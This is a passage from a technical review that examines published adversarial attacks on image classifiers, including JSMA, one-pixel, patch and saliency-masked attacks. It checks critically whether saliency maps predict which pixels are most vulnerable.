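Wang and colleagues attacked a WideResNet (a wider kind of ResNet) on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images per dataset, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a limit of 20,000 queries. Every attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded, so the number of queries is the useful measure there.

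| Source of the pixel order | CIFAR-10, average queries | ImageNet, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's own gradient | 1,510 | 86.1% |
| Surrogate's gradient | 1,997 to 2,052 | 57.6% to 60.0% |
| Random | 2,220 | 54.9% |

At eight queries per pixel, the attack on CIFAR-10 visited about 189 pixels on average when it followed the target's gradient and 278 when it went in random order. On ImageNet, 20,000 queries cover 2,500 pixels, or 5 per cent of the image. Within that limit, following the target's gradient beat random order by 31 percentage points. These results are good evidence that a gradient computed on the clean image predicts where small changes work. They also fit the linear calculation, in which a perfectly ranked 5 per cent of the values needed about a third of the budget that a random set needed.

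Most of the advantage disappeared when the order came from a surrogate model. The gain over random order on ImageNet was then 3 to 5 points, and a 3-point gain could be noise in a sample of 1,000 images.

A surrogate's usefulness for ranking pixels depends on whether the pixels with large gradients in the surrogate also have large gradients in the target. Wang and colleagues argue that a surrogate's order beats a random one as long as the two models' gradients are positively aligned at the pixel, meaning that the cosine of the angle between them, computed over the three colour entries, is above zero. But the cosine compares only the gradients' directions, and the ranking depends on their sizes. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has size 10 at pixel A and 1 at pixel B, while the target's has size 1 at A and 10 at B, all in the same direction. The cosine is 1 at both pixels, yet the surrogate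 ranks them in the wrong order. The surrogate's gradient direction also doesn't have to be right, because the attack tries all eight combinations on the target itself.

### One map or many

JSMA recomputes its saliency map after changing each pair of pixels. An attack that changes 32 pixels therefore uses 16 maps, and the clean image's map determines only the first two pixels. The attack's success doesn't show that this first map predicts the full set of changed pixels. In a linear model, the first map could be used at every step, because the Jacobian is the same at every image.

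Papernot and colleagues used the first map to predict how hard it would be to turn an image into the target class, taking the share of pixel pairs with a score of zero as their estimate. Averaged over pairs of digits, the estimate resembled the difficulty they had measured in real attacks, though they made the comparison by eye. The estimate doesn't predict which pixels the attack will change.

An easy direct test would be to save the 32 highest-ranked pixels of the clean image, run the attack, and count how many of them it changed. Two random sets of 32 MNIST pixels would share 1.3 on average. No one seems to have published this measurement for JSMA or other saliency attacks.

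The nearest evidence comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, which ranked pixels by the target model's own gradient. The attack succeeded on 50.3 per cent of images when it kept returning to the top 10 per cent of the original ranking, about 102 pixels, and on 97.4 per cent when it recomputed the ranking every 100 steps and started again from the top. The two results should have been nearly equal if the new rankings had begun with the same pixels, so the top of the ranking must change considerably within 100 steps.

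The attack with new maps could reach more than 102 pixels, which may explain much of its lead. Continuing down the original list succeeded on every image, so the lead doesn't show that recomputing the map is better. With a surrogate, the attack succeeded on 40.0 per cent of images when it recomputed the map every 100 steps, 29.9 per cent when it used the fixed top tenth, and 100 per cent when it used the full original list. The surrogate's ranking probably changes less during the attack, so restarting wastes queries on pixels that the attack has already tried.

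FastJSMA may provide a second comparison, because it appears to compute one map for all the pixels instead of a new map for each. Gao and colleagues count only two gradient calculations in their analysis, and the average time stayed between 318 and 411 microseconds as the number of pixels rose from 2 to 50. With one attempt per image, FastJSMA achieved 35.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, while JSMA achieved 43.79 per cent with repeated maps. The two attacks also score pixels differently, so recomputing the map may explain only part of this gap.

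Other sparse attacks differ in how much they rely on the clean image. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tests single-pixel changes on the original image, ranks them once and then samples combinations that favour the highest-ranked ones. *GreedyFool* (2020) uses the latest gradient at every iteration and readjusts all the pixels chosen so far. Carlini and Wagner start with every pixel free to change and gradually rule out the least useful ones, judging them by the gradient at an image that is already adversarial. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) learns the set of pixels during the attack and restarts from a random set if the attack is failing and the set hasn't changed for three iterations. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes Sparse-PGD as the strongest attack for a fixed number of pixels when the attacker has full access to the model.

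### The cost of large changes

JSMA can change a pixel by as much as 1, about 32 times a budget of 8/255. A derivative may poorly predict the effect of such a large change. Papernot and colleagues trained a toy network on the logical function AND, whose output should be 1 only if both inputs are 1. At the input (1, 0), the derivative with respect to the second input is small, so a saliency map would rank that input as unimportant. But raising it to 1 changes the correct output from 0 to 1. The network's output jumps from 0.11 to 0.95 as the second input goes from 0.37 to 0.43.

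Césaire and colleagues show an ImageNet example in which a version of JSMA that changes one colour value at a time failed after more than 3,000 iterations. Their own attack also chooses values by gradient, but it tries several random step sizes and keeps the best. It succeeded on the same image in fewer than 400 iterations. One image is weak evidence, and FastJSMA's success rate of 54.89 per cent suggests that large steps can work on ImageNet when any wrong class counts as success. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attributes the failures of sparse attacks to the rule for accepting changes rather than to the gradient. JSMA keeps every change without checking whether it helped.

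*Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2024) reports that JSMA altered roughly 20 per cent of pixels on average in tests on small colour images. The changes were clearly visible, and their total ℓ2 size was larger than that of FGSM's changes, which were slight but covered nearly every pixel.

The 20 per cent may overstate how many pixels an attack must change on an ordinary model, because the average includes models trained to discard irrelevant detail, and attacks on those models changed considerably more pixels. For the ImageNet images, Furutanpey and colleagues also had to use a version of JSMA that picks one pixel at a time, because the standard version needed too much memory. Still, 20 per cent is far more than the 4 per cent on MNIST. In Papernot and colleagues' tests, people correctly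 identified about 90 per cent of altered digits when the attack had changed less than 14.29 per cent of the pixels, and 71 per cent when it had changed more.

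## Changing one pixel or one small patch

JSMA and its successors choose pixels by gradient, so they can't show whether other pixels would have worked better. A search that uses no gradients can find vulnerable pixels independently of any saliency map. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) introduced such a search for an attacker who may change only one pixel, but to any colour. The attacker needs to see only the model's class probabilities.

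### Searching for one pixel without gradients

The attack uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search has four steps:

1. Draw 400 random candidates, with positions spread evenly over the image.
2. For each candidate, pick three others at random and combine them into a new one, c₁ + 0.5(c₂ − c₃).
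3. Try the new candidate on the model, and keep it if it beats the old one. On CIFAR-10 the better candidate usually means the one that gives the attacker's target class a higher probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times, or until the attack succeeds by a set margin.

If the three candidates are at horizontal positions 10, 20 and 14, the new one is at 10 + 0.5(20 − 14) = 13. As the candidates gather in one part of the image, the differences between them shrink, so the search takes smaller steps.

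Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks on two versions of CIFAR-10. One was the standard test set. The other came from the competition site Kaggle and contains images with added noise, blurring and similar damage. On the Kaggle version they also ran a random search, which tried random colours at random pixels. The attack success rates were:

| Network | Standard images | Kaggle images | Kaggle images, random search |
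|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolution Network | 22.60% | 68.71% | 49.70% |
| Network in Network | 35.20% | 72.85% | 41.72% |
| VGG16 | 31.40% | 63.53% | 15.57% |

The standard test is more informative because it used only images that the network classified correctly, while the Kaggle test also included misclassified images. All three networks date from 2014 or earlier, so the rates are now of historical interest.

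The successful changes on the Kaggle images averaged 123 to 145 of the 255 brightness steps per colour, at least 15 times a budget of 8/255. Su and colleagues suggest that Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which tiny changes to many inputs add up, might not be necessary. But they also report a 93.67 per cent success rate on Network in Network for FGSM, which changes every pixel. In a linear model with equal weights, changing one pixel of a 32 by 32 image by half the brightness range shifts the output only about 1/64 as much as changing every pixel by 8/255. Changing a single pixel can therefore succeed only if the image is already close to a class boundary, the pixel has an unusually large weight, or the network is far from linear.

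On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 16.04 per cent of 150 images against AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The search may have missed some vulnerable pixels because it made at most about 40,000 trials per image. That is less than one trial for each of an image's 51,529 pixels, compared with roughly 39 per pixel for a CIFAR-10 image.

Su and colleagues conclude from the random search that vulnerable pixels are quite common on two of the networks. The search result implies a different frequency depending on the number of tries, which the paper gives as both 100 per image and 80,000 evaluations. If 0.7 per cent of all combinations of pixel and colour work on an image, 100 random tries will find one about half the time. With 80,000 tries, the same success rate requires only 0.0009 per cent of combinations to work. The random search also isn't a random control for location, because it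 keeps the best of many positions.

### Moving the change to another pixel

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su tested how much the pixel's position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on two networks, LeNet and a ResNet. For each successful attack, they applied the same change to the original image at two other positions, once at a random pixel and once at one of the eight pixels adjacent to the pixel originally attacked.

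| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original one-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

In the ResNet column, the 33 per cent is a share of all 5,000 images, whereas the other two figures are shares of the 1,638 images on which the attack had already succeeded. The column therefore does not show that neighbouring pixels are almost as vulnerable as the original one. Moving the change by one pixel made it fail about two times in three. The shifted change still worked ten times as often as a change to a random pixel on the ResNet, and nearly seven times as often on LeNet.

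The effect of a given change clearly depends on its position, and the vulnerability often extends to a small region around the pixel. Vargas and Su attribute this spread to receptive fields, the patches of the image that each unit of a convolutional layer takes as input. Neighbouring pixels share many of these patches. This can't be the full explanation, because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. Moving the change by one pixel or by twenty shifts its direct effect on the first layer without altering the shape of that effect, except near the edges. The surrounding image content, or layers that treat positions differently, must account for the rest.

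Colour may be another reason the change works better on neighbouring pixels than on distant ones. Adjacent pixels usually have similar colours, so there is similar room to brighten or darken them. A distant pixel may already be near white, so a large increase in brightness would barely change it.

Vargas and Su didn't compare the successful positions with a saliency map, so the test doesn't show that one would have found the vulnerable region. They found that successes on the ResNet clustered near the centre of the image, while failed attempts lay farther out and were more evenly spread. Objects in CIFAR-10 photographs are usually near the centre, so a saliency map could do better than random pixels just by highlighting the middle. A good experiment would compare the pixels the map highlights with a central block of the same size and with random pixels.

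Vargas and Su also traced how far each change spread through the network by comparing the feature maps of the clean and altered images. Some failed changes spread as strongly as successful ones. One failed change strongly affected the last layer but lowered the network's confidence only from 100 to 99 per cent. The average size of the disturbance didn't separate successes from failures, so even directly measuring a pixel's influence inside the network can be a poor way to predict whether the answer will change.

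A follow-up, *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021), compared saliency maps before and after attacks on a ResNet. After a pixel attack, the saliency for the new, wrong class often moved to the altered pixels. After a PGD attack, it became more diffuse. These results come from example images and describe how the attacks change the maps. Kotyan and Vargas didn't measure whether the altered pixels ranked highly on the clean image's map, which they would have to do if saliency predicted where attacks work.

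### Influence maps

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, did choose the pixel in advance. They score each pixel by its influence on the model's probability for its current answer. For one pixel of a greyscale image, their measure reduces to

$$\text{FI}_i = \frac{g_{\hat{y}}^2}{\sum_c p_c\, g_c^2}, \qquad g_c = \frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i}$$

where ŷ is the current answer and p_c is the probability of class c. The numerator measures how strongly the pixel affects the current answer, and the denominator how strongly it affects the probabilities of all the classes together. For colour images, Shu and Zhu average the maps of the three colours.

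The score ignores the size of a pixel's effect, which is a serious weakness in a guide for attacks. Suppose a model gives two classes the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A pixel with derivatives 0.2 and −0.8 scores 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. A pixel with derivatives 2 and −8 also scores 4/16 = 0.25, although changing it by the same amount has ten times the effect. With two classes, every pixel that has any effect gets the same score. With more classes, the score depends on how the effect is divided among the rival classes, but still not on its size.

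Shu and Zhu designed the measure to be unaffected by scale because they also use it to compare the parameters of different network layers, whose scales may differ greatly. But pixels all share one brightness scale, and an attacker needs to know the effect per unit of brightness.

Shu and Zhu report that the high scores in their example maps were mainly in or around the object. When they altered the highest-scoring pixel in one MNIST digit and one CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, a ResNet-50's predictions changed significantly. They chose both images partly for their large overall influence scores. An image's overall score is generally (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of the predicted class, so a large score means that the model is relatively unsure. They describe the initial probabilities as high, but 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images scored below 0.678, which corresponds to a probability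 of about 0.6. The two images may have been easy to attack at many pixels. Shu and Zhu didn't try random pixels or give a success rate over a larger set of images, so the examples don't show that the map helped.

### Starting the search at salient pixels

Kumar, Ben Daya and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Explainability*, used SmoothGrad, the averaged gradient map, to guide the one-pixel search. They assume that pixels with higher sensitivity on the map are more susceptible to attack. Their method draws the initial candidates for differential evolution only from pixels that score above 0.5. Later candidates can apparently move elsewhere, so the final pixel need not score above 0.5.

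The tests used SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, with five runs of each attack. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary search took an average of about 36 rounds and the guided search about 2.4. The two averages seem to cover different sets of images, so the gap may overstate the benefit of guidance. Dividing the total time by the average time gives 100 images for the ordinary search but only about 65 for the guided one.

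The guided average may therefore leave out the failures. If 65 images take 2.4 rounds each and 35 failures run to a limit of 100 rounds, the average is 36.6, almost the same as the ordinary search's figure. Su and colleagues used a limit of 100, but Kumar and colleagues don't state theirs. Still, the match suggests that most or all of the apparent gain on CIFAR-10 comes from how Kumar and colleagues calculated the averages.

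Their other experiment used 500 images derived from ImageNet. They reported times for successful attacks only, so the comparison is fairer. The guided search took an average of 7.3 rounds and the ordinary one 9.5, so the guided search needed 23 per cent fewer. Dividing total time by average time, as before, gives about 59 successes per run for both methods, or 12 per cent of the images. Starting at salient pixels made the search somewhat faster but doesn't seem to have made more images vulnerable.

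Kumar and colleagues did not run a random control, such as starting the search from equally many random pixels or from a block of the same size elsewhere in the image. The block control would matter because differential evolution takes smaller steps when its candidates start close together, which could change its speed wherever the block lies. The method's assumption is also doubtful for large changes, because the plain gradient ranked them poorly in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, though SmoothGrad might do better.

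### Patches away from the object

A small patch gives the attacker many more pixels to change, and it can succeed well away from anything that looks important. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a 42 by 42 pixel square in 299 by 299 pixel images, about 2 per cent of the area. They put the square near a corner so that it was unlikely to cover the main object, and optimised its contents to make Inception v3 output a chosen wrong class.

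When Karmon and colleagues fitted a patch to a single image and position, the model gave a wrong answer in 98 per cent of trials and the specific wrong answer they had chosen in 91 per cent. These patches could contain values outside the normal brightness range, which no real image file could store. Shifting a finished patch by even one pixel restored the original answer with high confidence, but the researchers could nearly always fit a new patch at whichever corner they picked. The shifted patch failed because it had been fitted to its exact position, so its failure does not show that the neighbouring position was safe. Nor can we infer that the random pixels in Vargas and Su's test were safe.

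Karmon and colleagues also trained patches for 14 target classes, using many images and positions at once. They then moved each patch across 100 new images, testing every second pixel position. On average, the patch changed the model's original answer at 97 per cent of positions and produced the target class with at least 90 per cent confidence at 83 per cent of them. A saliency map could do very little to improve the choice of position, because the patches worked almost everywhere. This test also used patches with values outside the normal range.

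In the bottom right corner, patches restricted to the normal range removed the original answer in 78.9 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for unrestricted patches. Testing these weaker patches in many positions would be a better test of location, because there would be more failures to predict. The results also varied greatly with the class of the image. The patch for "baseball" gave that class an average score of 1.00 on hummingbirds but 0.18 on academic gowns.

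Godfrey and colleagues' scaling rule helps to explain why changing only a corner of the image can fool a classifier. If the patch's pixels have average gradients, changing 2 per cent of the values by up to 1 is about as strong as changing the whole image by up to 5/255, which is enough to fool most classifiers without special training. A patch in the corner may well work, then, even if the corner is less sensitive than the object.

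Karmon and colleagues also used gradient steps to adjust 2,800 whole patched images until the patch no longer affected the model's answer. They then located the 42 by 42 window with the largest adjustments in each image. When they ranked windows by the largest single value, the top window overlapped the patch in less than 1 per cent of cases. When they ranked windows by total adjustment, it did so in about 0.1 per cent of cases for unrestricted patches and 5 per cent for patches within the normal range. A randomly placed window would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7 per cent of the time, so most of these figures are below chance.

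These results are good evidence that gradients often fail to locate a patch that is already causing an error. They don't show how the same corner ranked on the clean image, which an attacker would use to choose a position. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against patches, says in its summary of earlier attacks that the LaVAN patches were inserted at "nonsalient regions". That is a reasonable guess for the corners of a photograph, but Karmon and colleagues chose the corners to avoid the object and didn't measure their saliency beforehand.

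## Attacks confined to the pixels a saliency map selects

A saliency map can select thousands of pixels at once for a masked attack. Most of the published evidence on how well this works comes from masked attacks without a random control, or from observing where whole-image attacks make their changes.

### Where unrestricted attacks put their changes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, tested whether the largest changes in an adversarial example also do the most damage. They used 5,000 adversarial examples made from ImageNet images, with four attacks and two classifiers, Inception v3 and a ResNet with 101 layers. Each attack aimed for a chosen wrong class t. They divided the image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, took the perturbation out of one square at a time, and measured how the logits moved:

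$$s_i = \big[Z_y(x' - \delta_i) - Z_y(x')\big] + \big[Z_t(x') - Z_t(x' - \delta_i)\big]$$

Here x′ is the adversarial image, δ_i the perturbation in square i, and Z_y and Z_t the logits of the correct class and the target class. If either bracket is negative, a small positive number replaces it. A high score means removing the perturbation in that square moves the model's output far back towards the correct class.

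Xu and colleagues then correlated the scores with the ℓ2 size of the perturbation in each square. They plot the coefficients but describe only their order in the text. The correlation was strongest for Str-attack, which penalises changes by groups of pixels and so leaves whole regions untouched. It was weakest for iterative FGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps and changes every pixel. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the ℓ2 norm, and EAD, which penalises ℓ1 and ℓ2 size together, fell in between.

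A linear model explains most of this order. If two pixels have weights 3 and 1, an attack that minimises the ℓ2 norm changes them in proportion to their weights, say by 0.3 and 0.1. Removing the first change moves the output by 0.9 and removing the second moves it by 0.1, so the larger change has the higher score. A sign attack changes both pixels by the same amount, say 0.2. The scores are then 0.6 and 0.2, but they can't correlate with the size of the change because it is the same for both pixels. The weak correlation for iterative FGSM is therefore no evidence that location matters less under an ℓ∞ budget.

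The strong correlations are also less informative than they look, because each score depends on the size of the change. If two pixels each had a weight of 1 and an attack changed them by 0.3 and 0.1, their scores would be 0.3 and 0.1. Size and score would correlate perfectly even though the model is equally sensitive to both pixels. Dividing each score by the size of the change would fix this.

A second experiment is more convincing. Xu and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring squares, which together made up about 30 per cent of the total score, and ran each attack again on the remaining squares. These are the averages for the ResNet:

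| Attack | Values changed, full attack | Values changed, selected squares | ℓ2 norm, full attack | ℓ2 norm, selected squares | Success rate, selected squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 96.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 100% |
| EAD | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 100% |
| Str-attack | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 100% |

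The Carlini–Wagner row is the most useful, since that attack is designed to minimise the ℓ2 norm. It needed only 4 per cent more ℓ2 distortion when restricted to about 8 per cent of the values. Godfrey and colleagues' scaling rule predicts that a random 8 per cent would need about 3.6 times the distortion of the full attack. For iterative FGSM, the largest change to any value roughly doubled, from 0.017 to 0.035, while the rule predicts a factor of 4.4 for a random set of the same size. The high-scoring squares seem much better to attack than random ones, although Xu and colleagues didn't attack random squares for comparison.

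However, the scores come from an adversarial example that already works. They show that damage is concentrated in a small part of the image, but not that anyone could have found that part beforehand.

Xu and colleagues measured how much of the perturbation fell on the 30 per cent of the image that a class activation map ranked highest, dividing the ℓ2 norm inside that region by the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation. They describe a value near 1 as perfect prediction of the perturbation's location. The chance level is about 0.55, because a perturbation spread evenly over the image scores √0.3 whatever the map highlights. Str-attack again scored highest and iterative FGSM lowest, as expected from how evenly each attack spreads its changes.

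The same problem affects *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images* (Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues, 2020), which seems to point the other way. It used VGG16 on two-class problems and compared the regions that mattered for classification, according to class activation maps, with the regions that FGSM had changed most. The average structural similarity between them was only 0.19 to 0.30, where 1 means identical images. But FGSM's changes are nearly uniform in size, so any differences between regions would come mainly from clipping pixel values at black and white. On the handwritten digits and the small clothing images, the model still classified more than 90 per cent of the attacked images correctly, so those maps mostly show changes that did not cause errors.

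Chattopadhyay and colleagues also set the pixels in the "vulnerable but unimportant" region to a constant and attacked again. Accuracy under attack rose from 6–8 per cent to about 45 per cent on images of blood cells with and without malaria. On images of cats and dogs, it stayed at 3.5 per cent for one class and fell from 7.4 to 2.7 per cent for the other. They did not blank a random region of the same size for comparison, so the malaria result could be due to the blanking itself.

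Better observational evidence comes from an attack that chooses its pixels without using saliency, so any match with saliency can't be built into the method. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) describes a local search that queries the model, uses no gradients and changes about 0.5 per cent of an ImageNet image's pixels on average. The pixels it chose tended to have high saliency scores, as Simonyan and colleagues define them. The paper also reports that random sets of around 50 pixels could fool models on high-resolution images after a few tries, but that smaller changes were enough when the attack chose the pixels carefully.

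### Why much of a perturbation is unnecessary

Zhao, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Pixel Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks for Images*, found that a considerable part of the perturbation from some widely used attacks may contribute little to the model's wrong answer. They proposed a probabilistic method for finding the most vulnerable pixels, and reported that existing attacks remain as effective when they mainly change those pixels.

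The unnecessary changes need not be on insensitive pixels. *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* (2022) reports that when random parts of finished perturbations were deleted, accuracy improved significantly for most attacks only after at least 60 per cent of the perturbation was gone. Because the deletion was random, it did not favour insensitive pixels. In a linear model, deleting a random 60 per cent leaves about 40 per cent of the shift in the output. If the answer is still wrong, the original perturbation must have shifted the output by at least about 2.5 times the margin.

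An attack with a fixed budget often changes the image more than it needs to, because it keeps raising the loss after the model's answer has changed. An experimenter can then remove much of the perturbation without restoring the right answer, even if every pixel is equally sensitive. To show that location matters, the experimenter has to remove the same amount of perturbation from pixels that the saliency map ranks low and from random pixels, and find that removing it from the low-ranked pixels does less to restore the right answer.

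### Attacks on activation-map regions

Two attacks from the early 2020s use class activation maps to decide where to change an image. The attack in *CAMERAS* allows changes outside the salient region but penalises them in the loss that PGD minimises. Changes inside the region are not penalised. On ResNet-50, with each image's least likely class as the target, this reduced the norm of the perturbation by 56.5 per cent on average, and the model's confidence in the wrong class was almost total.

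Ordinary PGD does not minimise its perturbation within the budget, so a penalty on almost any part of the image could reduce the norm. If the norm is ℓ2 and the remaining changes keep their original size, a reduction of 56.5 per cent corresponds to changing 19 per cent of the pixels. Godfrey and colleagues' random masks became much less effective only when they selected fewer than about 10 per cent of the pixels. But their attacks succeeded with any wrong class, which is easier than reaching the least likely one, so a random 19 per cent might do worse here.

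In *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) confined their attack to the region that Grad-CAM marks for the correct class, and gave more weight to higher-scoring pixels there. The attack succeeded on 99.89 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against ResNet-18 and 99.80 per cent of ImageNet images against VGG-19. They conclude that changes in this region are more effective than changes elsewhere.

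They support this with an experiment on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in which they blanked out pixels instead of attacking them. Accuracy fell by no more than 3 percentage points when they set everything outside the region to 0, and by at least 60 when they blanked out the region itself. This shows that the region contains what the models need to recognise the object, but they didn't compare small adversarial changes inside and outside the region.

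The region also seems to be very large. Qian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack changed an average of 2,333 of the 3,072 colour values (76 per cent), although they describe the region as smaller than the rest of the image. In the linear model, an attack confined to a random 76 per cent of the values would need only about 15 per cent more ℓ2 distortion than an attack on the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the confined attack's perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.40, compared with 0.49 for the Carlini–Wagner attack on the whole image. A confined attack can't beat the best possible attack on the full image, so the Carlini–Wagner attack must have missed smaller perturbations. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how well each attack optimises, and gives little evidence about where perturbations work best. On ImageNet, the confined attack changed about half as many values as the Carlini–Wagner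 attack but had a larger ℓ2 norm (1.33 compared with 1.13).

Qian and colleagues also shrank the region and found that the success rate didn't fall. They attribute this to the most important pixels always staying inside it. But their attack has no fixed budget and only has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Such an attack can make up for a smaller region with larger changes, so its success rate can hide large differences between locations. In the experiment where Reddy and Gujral shrank a central region, the success rate of FGSM, which has a fixed step, fell from 76 to 22 per cent as the region shrank to a quarter of the image, while that of the Carlini–Wagner attack stayed between 72 and 88 per cent at every size.

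Maps of the correct class may also mislead because an attack can lower the correct class, raise a wrong one, or do both, and the pixels that raise the wrong class may lie elsewhere. Xu and colleagues confined Str-attack to the top region of the correct class's activation map while making a flatworm image classify as a "knot". The largest ℓ2 distortion in any part of the image rose from 0.25 to 1.2. This is a single example, and confining any attack to 30 per cent of the image would cause some increase, but the explanation that other pixels raise the wrong class fits the formula for the loss gradient.

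### Sensitive pixels and sufficient pixels

Qian and colleagues' blanking test does not separate sensitivity from sufficiency. A pixel is sensitive if a small change to it moves the output a lot, whereas a set of pixels is sufficient if the model gives the same output when shown only that set. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAMS, a method that searches for small sufficient sets.

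SEAMS gives every pixel a mask value M between 0 and 1, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "replace". The replacement is a mixture of a heavily distorted copy of the image and a heavily blurred one. The method then adjusts the mask by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{M,\,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(\tilde{x}_M) - g(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\alpha$$

where g is the output to preserve, such as the probability of the predicted class, and x̃_M is the image after replacement. The average is over random crops, rotations and similar alterations of x̃_M, so that the mask doesn't depend on one exact view. The number α limits the average mask value, and λ sets the cost of keeping more of the image visible. The pixels compete for this limited allowance, so most mask values end up close to 0 or 1.

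Images with several identical objects show how the two properties differ. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, changing any strawberry affects the model's output, so a sensitivity map highlights all of them. One strawberry is enough for the model to classify the image as "strawberry", so SEAMS tends to keep one or a few and leave out the others. An attacker may find the omitted strawberries just as useful as the ones SEAMS keeps.

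Suppose each of three strawberries adds 5 to the score for "strawberry", and the model gives that answer whenever the score is above 4. Any one strawberry is sufficient for that answer, but erasing one leaves a score of 10, so the answer doesn't change. An attack that can only erase evidence has to erase all three. A real attack can also alter the pixels of one strawberry until they count against "strawberry" or in favour of another class. Attacks on sufficient pixels can therefore succeed, but those pixels aren't guaranteed to be the best ones to attack.

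### The masked attack on two vision transformers

Trędowicz and colleagues tested this with a masked PGD attack on ImageNet images. For each saliency method, the attack could change only the 5 per cent of pixels that the method ranked highest, about 2,500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The two models, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and process them together. The saliency methods included DAVE and LeGrad, which are suited to transformers.

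The next table gives the success rates at a budget of 8/255, with 95 per cent Wilson intervals calculated for this report using the number of images that the percentages imply.

| Method that chose the pixels | ViT-B/16 | 95% interval | DeiT-III-B/16 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 93–100% | 71.8% | 61–80% |
| Gradient times input | 97.5% | 91–99% | 61.2% | 51–71% |
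| SmoothGrad | 92.6% | 85–97% | 56.5% | 46–67% |
| DAVE | 92.6% | 85–97% | 62.4% | 52–72% |
| LeGrad | 90.1% | 82–95% | 65.9% | 55–75% |
| SEAMS | 85.2% | 76–91% | 56.5% | 46–67% |

The paper reports a sample of 100 correctly classified images, but its success rates are not all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 images. The ViT-B/16 figures all fit a sample of 81 images, and the DeiT-III-B/16 figures all fit 85. Perhaps Trędowicz and colleagues drew 100 images and attacked only those that each model classified correctly.

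Every method attacked the same images, so overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good. On ViT-B/16, the attack guided by integrated gradients failed on one image and the attack guided by SEAMS failed on 12. If the SEAMS attack also failed on that one image, the integrated gradients attack alone succeeded on 11 images and the SEAMS attack alone on none. Otherwise, the split is 12 to 1. In either case, two equally good methods would produce a split this uneven less than 0.4 per cent of the time, so the difference is probably real.

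The other gaps are less certain. SmoothGrad beat SEAMS by six images on ViT-B/16. The published figures are compatible with a split of 6 to 0 among the images where the two methods' results differed, which would be moderately good evidence, or 12 to 6, which would be weak. On DeiT-III-B/16 the two methods tied, and integrated gradients led both by 13 images. That lead could also be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the failures overlap.

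Trędowicz and colleagues interpret the lower success of SEAMS as support for the distinction between sufficiency and sensitivity. The tie with SmoothGrad complicates this interpretation, because SmoothGrad was very poor at finding sufficient pixels. When ViT-B/16 was given only the top 10 per cent of pixels, with plausible values filled in elsewhere, the average probability of the correct class was 74.2 per cent for SEAMS, 51.0 per cent for integrated gradients and 14.3 per cent for SmoothGrad. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between this measure and attack success is about −0.2 on ViT-B/16 and about 0 on DeiT-III-B/16. Six methods are too few to estimate a correlation well, but there is no sign that attacks work better on pixels selected by a map that explains the prediction better.

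SEAMS may also be at a disadvantage because its masks may cover less than 5 per cent of the image. In a separate run on ten images, the masks that preserved ViT-B/16's class probability had an average budget of 0.015, so they kept at most about 1.5 per cent of the image on average. If the masks in the attack were that small, more than two thirds of the "top 5 per cent" came from pixels that SEAMS had given values near 0 and barely ranked. The masks may have been larger in the attack, since SEAMS keeps more pixels when it runs for fewer steps.

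The paper also reports ε*, defined as the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. This definition is ambiguous for a set of images. It can't mean success on every image, because ε* is 2/255 for integrated gradients on ViT-B/16 even though the attack still fails on one image at 8/255. It might mean success on at least half of the images. The reported values are all 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, so a small difference between two methods could look like a factor of two. For example, SmoothGrad and SEAMS have the same success rate at 8/255 on DeiT-III-B/16, but ε* is 4/255 for SmoothGrad and 8/255 for SEAMS.

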